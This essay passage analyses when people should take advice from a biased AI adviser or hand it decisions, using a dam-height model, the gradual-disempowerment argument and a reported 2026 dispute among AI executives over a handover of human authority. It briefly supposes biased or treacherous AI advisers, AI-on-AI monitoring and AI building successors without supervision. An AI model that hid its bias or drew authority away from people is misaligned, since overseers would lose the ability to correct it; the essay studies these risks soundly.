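At the boundaries, 2/15 and 7/15 of the way up the range, the adviser is indifferent between two messages. If the best height is 13.3 metres, it prefers 18.3, which is 11.7 metres from both 6.7 and 30, the midpoints of the two lowest ranges. This holds at every boundary only if each range is wider than the one below it by 20 metres, which is four times the bias. Four messages would need more than 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 metres, and only 100 are available.

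A larger bias allows fewer messages, and with a bias of 25 metres or more the adviser can say nothing useful. An adviser can reveal everything if it shares the listener's interests and nothing if its interests are directly opposed, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

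### When it pays to let the adviser decide

Without advice, the ministers would build a 50-metre dam, with an expected loss of 0.083. The three messages reduce this to 0.016. If the ministers let the adviser choose the height, the dam is always exactly 5 metres too high, and the loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. The adviser's knowledge helps them far more than its small bias hurts them, and most of that knowledge is lost when the adviser can only send messages.

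Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that people do better to hand a decision to a better-informed agent than to take its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with their own uncertainty. For the dam, the figures are:

| Adviser's bias | Loss with advice | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 10 m | 0.031 | 0.010 |
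| 20 m | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 25 m | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 30 m | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 40 m | 0.083 | 0.160 |

Handing over the decision stops being the better choice for the ministers once the adviser's bias exceeds 1/√12, or about 0.29. That is the typical error they would make if they chose the height without advice (the square root of 0.083), so they should hand over the decision if the adviser's bias would do less harm than their own ignorance.

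Dessein found that keeping a veto, as many people would want the ministers to do, typically leaves the person who delegates a decision worse off than delegating it fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A likely reason is that an adviser facing a veto proposes whatever will be accepted, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

A fixed limit works better in this example. Suppose the ministers forbid any dam above 95 metres and otherwise let the adviser choose. The limit matters only when the best height is above 90 metres, and in those cases the best height averages 95 metres. The expected loss falls slightly, from 0.0025 to 0.0023. With a bias of 30 metres, a limit of 70 metres reduces the loss from 0.090 to 0.054, so handing over the decision becomes better than having no adviser.

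All these results assume that the ministers know the adviser's bias. People who use AI systems don't know the size or direction of the systems' bias, and the developers may not either. Because loss grows with the square of the error, a small chance of a large bias can make the expected loss high even when the average bias is small. Suppose the ministers think there is a 90 percent chance that the adviser has no bias and a 10 percent chance that it wants a dam 100 metres too high. The average bias is only 10 metres, but the expected loss from letting the adviser decide is 0.1, which is worse than having no adviser.

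### Asking several advisers

The ministers could also consult several advisers with different biases. Suppose they have to choose the dam's location as well as its height. One adviser wants the dam too high but has no bias about its location. Another, whose maker owns land by the river, wants it too far upstream but has no bias about its height. If the ministers ask each adviser only about the matter on which it is unbiased, and ignore anything else it says, both have reason to answer exactly. The economist Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that this also works with advisers who are biased on both matters, as long as their biases point in different directions.

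The ministers would still have to know each adviser's bias. They would also need advisers with different biases, and AI systems trained on much of the same text by similar methods may share the same ones. If every available system recommends building the dam too high, the ministers have no other system to consult about its height. Telling one copy of a model to argue as an engineer and another as a conservationist would change their arguments, but might leave the same bias in both.

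### The right to decide and the power to decide

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority who knows little about the options will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests are close enough. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the manager keeps the right to decide.

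An engineer who did best by always following a more accurate adviser would have no real authority. She would sign every decision but never change one. To regain some authority, she would have to learn something the adviser didn't know or find a way to check its answers.

With a yes-or-no decision, advice and rule can lead to the same result. If the woman can only stay or leave, and always does what the machine recommends, her life goes just as it would if the machine decided for her.

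The woman's formal authority can still protect her. She could stop following the machine if she learned that its maker was taking commissions from divorce lawyers, whereas she couldn't dismiss a ruler so easily. But this protects her only if she finds out and can still manage without the machine.

### How each step can pay

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose real authority over a whole civilisation in this way, without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

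1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
2. AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of this work, including making decisions. Organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't.
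3. Once institutions no longer need people, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to correct them.
4. Failures in one area will spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws.
5. People could therefore lose control of their future permanently.

A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits. In a milder outcome, people would stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, but have less and less influence over what the economy produced.

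Sensible individual decisions can lead to a bad collective result. Suppose ten governments are each considering whether to let AI run their trade policy. Each one that does so gains 3 units of benefit, but all ten governments lose 1, because world trade becomes harder for people to understand and control. A government therefore gains a net 2 by switching, whatever the others do. If all ten switch, each gains 3 and loses 10, leaving it 7 worse off than before.

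Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes the same pressure on companies in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. If a company's AI systems can negotiate, invest and manufacture better than its staff, and people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to those systems.

People who are no longer needed might not be neglected. Rich countries look after pensioners whose work they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. AI systems that cared about people might also serve them without needing them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would still push people out even if each system did what its designers intended.

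Governments have limited harmful competition before, for example by banning child labour, so the second step isn't inevitable either. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far.

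### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand over decisions to AI. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). She also cited public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

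Rival executives had already spoken against such a handover without naming Anthropic. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he thought AI could give everyone greater agency, but that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency would be "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

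Amodei replied the day Mills's article appeared, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said the same argument rules out government by AI.

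He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating tasks would save many lives, but that some tasks might need limits. For example, Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one new model after another without meaningful human supervision. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

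The three executives hardly differ in their public statements. All of them reject government by AI, and all of their companies are building systems that do more and more on their own. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for a ministry where AI drafts the budget, forecasts its effects and writes the minister's answers to her critics. Each is a task, but together they could leave the minister with only formal authority. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic, which said in its filing to go public that each version of Claude speeds up development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September.

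Ball told a Harvard audience that people in the industry expect AI to replace humans as the main force in society because they think this is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good. He calls this expectation a "silent consensus" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). If he is right, the executives can all sincerely oppose a handover and still bring one about.

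In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. Mowshowitz objects that this would require capping the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

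### The case for handing over

Supporters of a handover argue that for some decisions, such as how to treat a patient, the result matters far more than who decides. If AI demonstrably makes such decisions better than any person, people who insist on the final say will sometimes overrule it wrongly, and others will die as a result. Mills reports that supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

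The comparison works best for decisions that people make often and whose results they can see. Regulators can count crashes per million miles and take a bad model off the road. They can't do the same for decisions about war, which are rare and differ greatly from one another. A good record on ordinary decisions doesn't rule out a treacherous adviser.

Supporters can accept this and hand over only the decisions where AI has a proven record. Each handover seems reasonable on its own, but the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would begin this way.

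### The case against, and the replies to it

One argument against a handover is that people might be unable to reverse it. Suppose letting AI run a country's defences is worth 1 a year for fifty years, but there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would wipe out this gain. If people could take back control when the flaw appeared, the flaw would cause a loss of 10, and the handover's expected value would be 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 10, or 47. If they couldn't, and the loss was 2,000, the expected value would be −52.5. The AI's usual decisions are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether people can take back control.

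Supporters of handing control to AI can answer that people also make irreversible mistakes, such as a nuclear war that AI would have prevented. This reply is strong if the danger from human decisions is large and immediate. Otherwise, waiting has an advantage, because people who keep control this year can still hand it over next year.

People may also lose the skills they would need to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to begin early, because companies and students will stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

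In the model of the dam, if the ministry's own engineers can narrow the best height down to a 20-metre range, the ministers should let the adviser decide only if its bias is below about 5.8 metres. If the ministry stops training engineers and the range grows back to 100 metres, the ministers should let the adviser decide even if its bias is as high as 28.9 metres, five times the earlier limit, although the adviser hasn't improved.

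People have given up many skills without regret, such as navigating by the stars, and they can preserve important ones through practice, as pilots do in simulators. A government could likewise pay engineers to plan dams without AI. But it would have to keep paying for work that AI did better, while competing with governments that had stopped doing so.

Amodei's argument about legitimacy would apply even if AI never made a mistake. The rabbis who overruled the voice from heaven took a similar view. Supporters of a handover can reply that the people who die because of a worse human decision didn't consent to it either. They can also point out that citizens could vote for a handover, which would make it legitimate at least at the start.

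Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* uses the argument from legitimacy against Amodei himself. It says that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that companies like his have already made this decision for everyone else. Amodei could answer that elected governments have the power to forbid building it, but a government's failure to act is weak evidence that its citizens agree with the companies' decision.

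Citizens who voted for a handover would also need a way to reverse it. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball observes that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of large numbers of people, including soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines replaced the soldiers and officials, and data centres supplied the revenue, rulers would no longer need this cooperation. A constitution could still give citizens the right to take power back from an AI by voting, but the vote would succeed only if the machines obeyed it.
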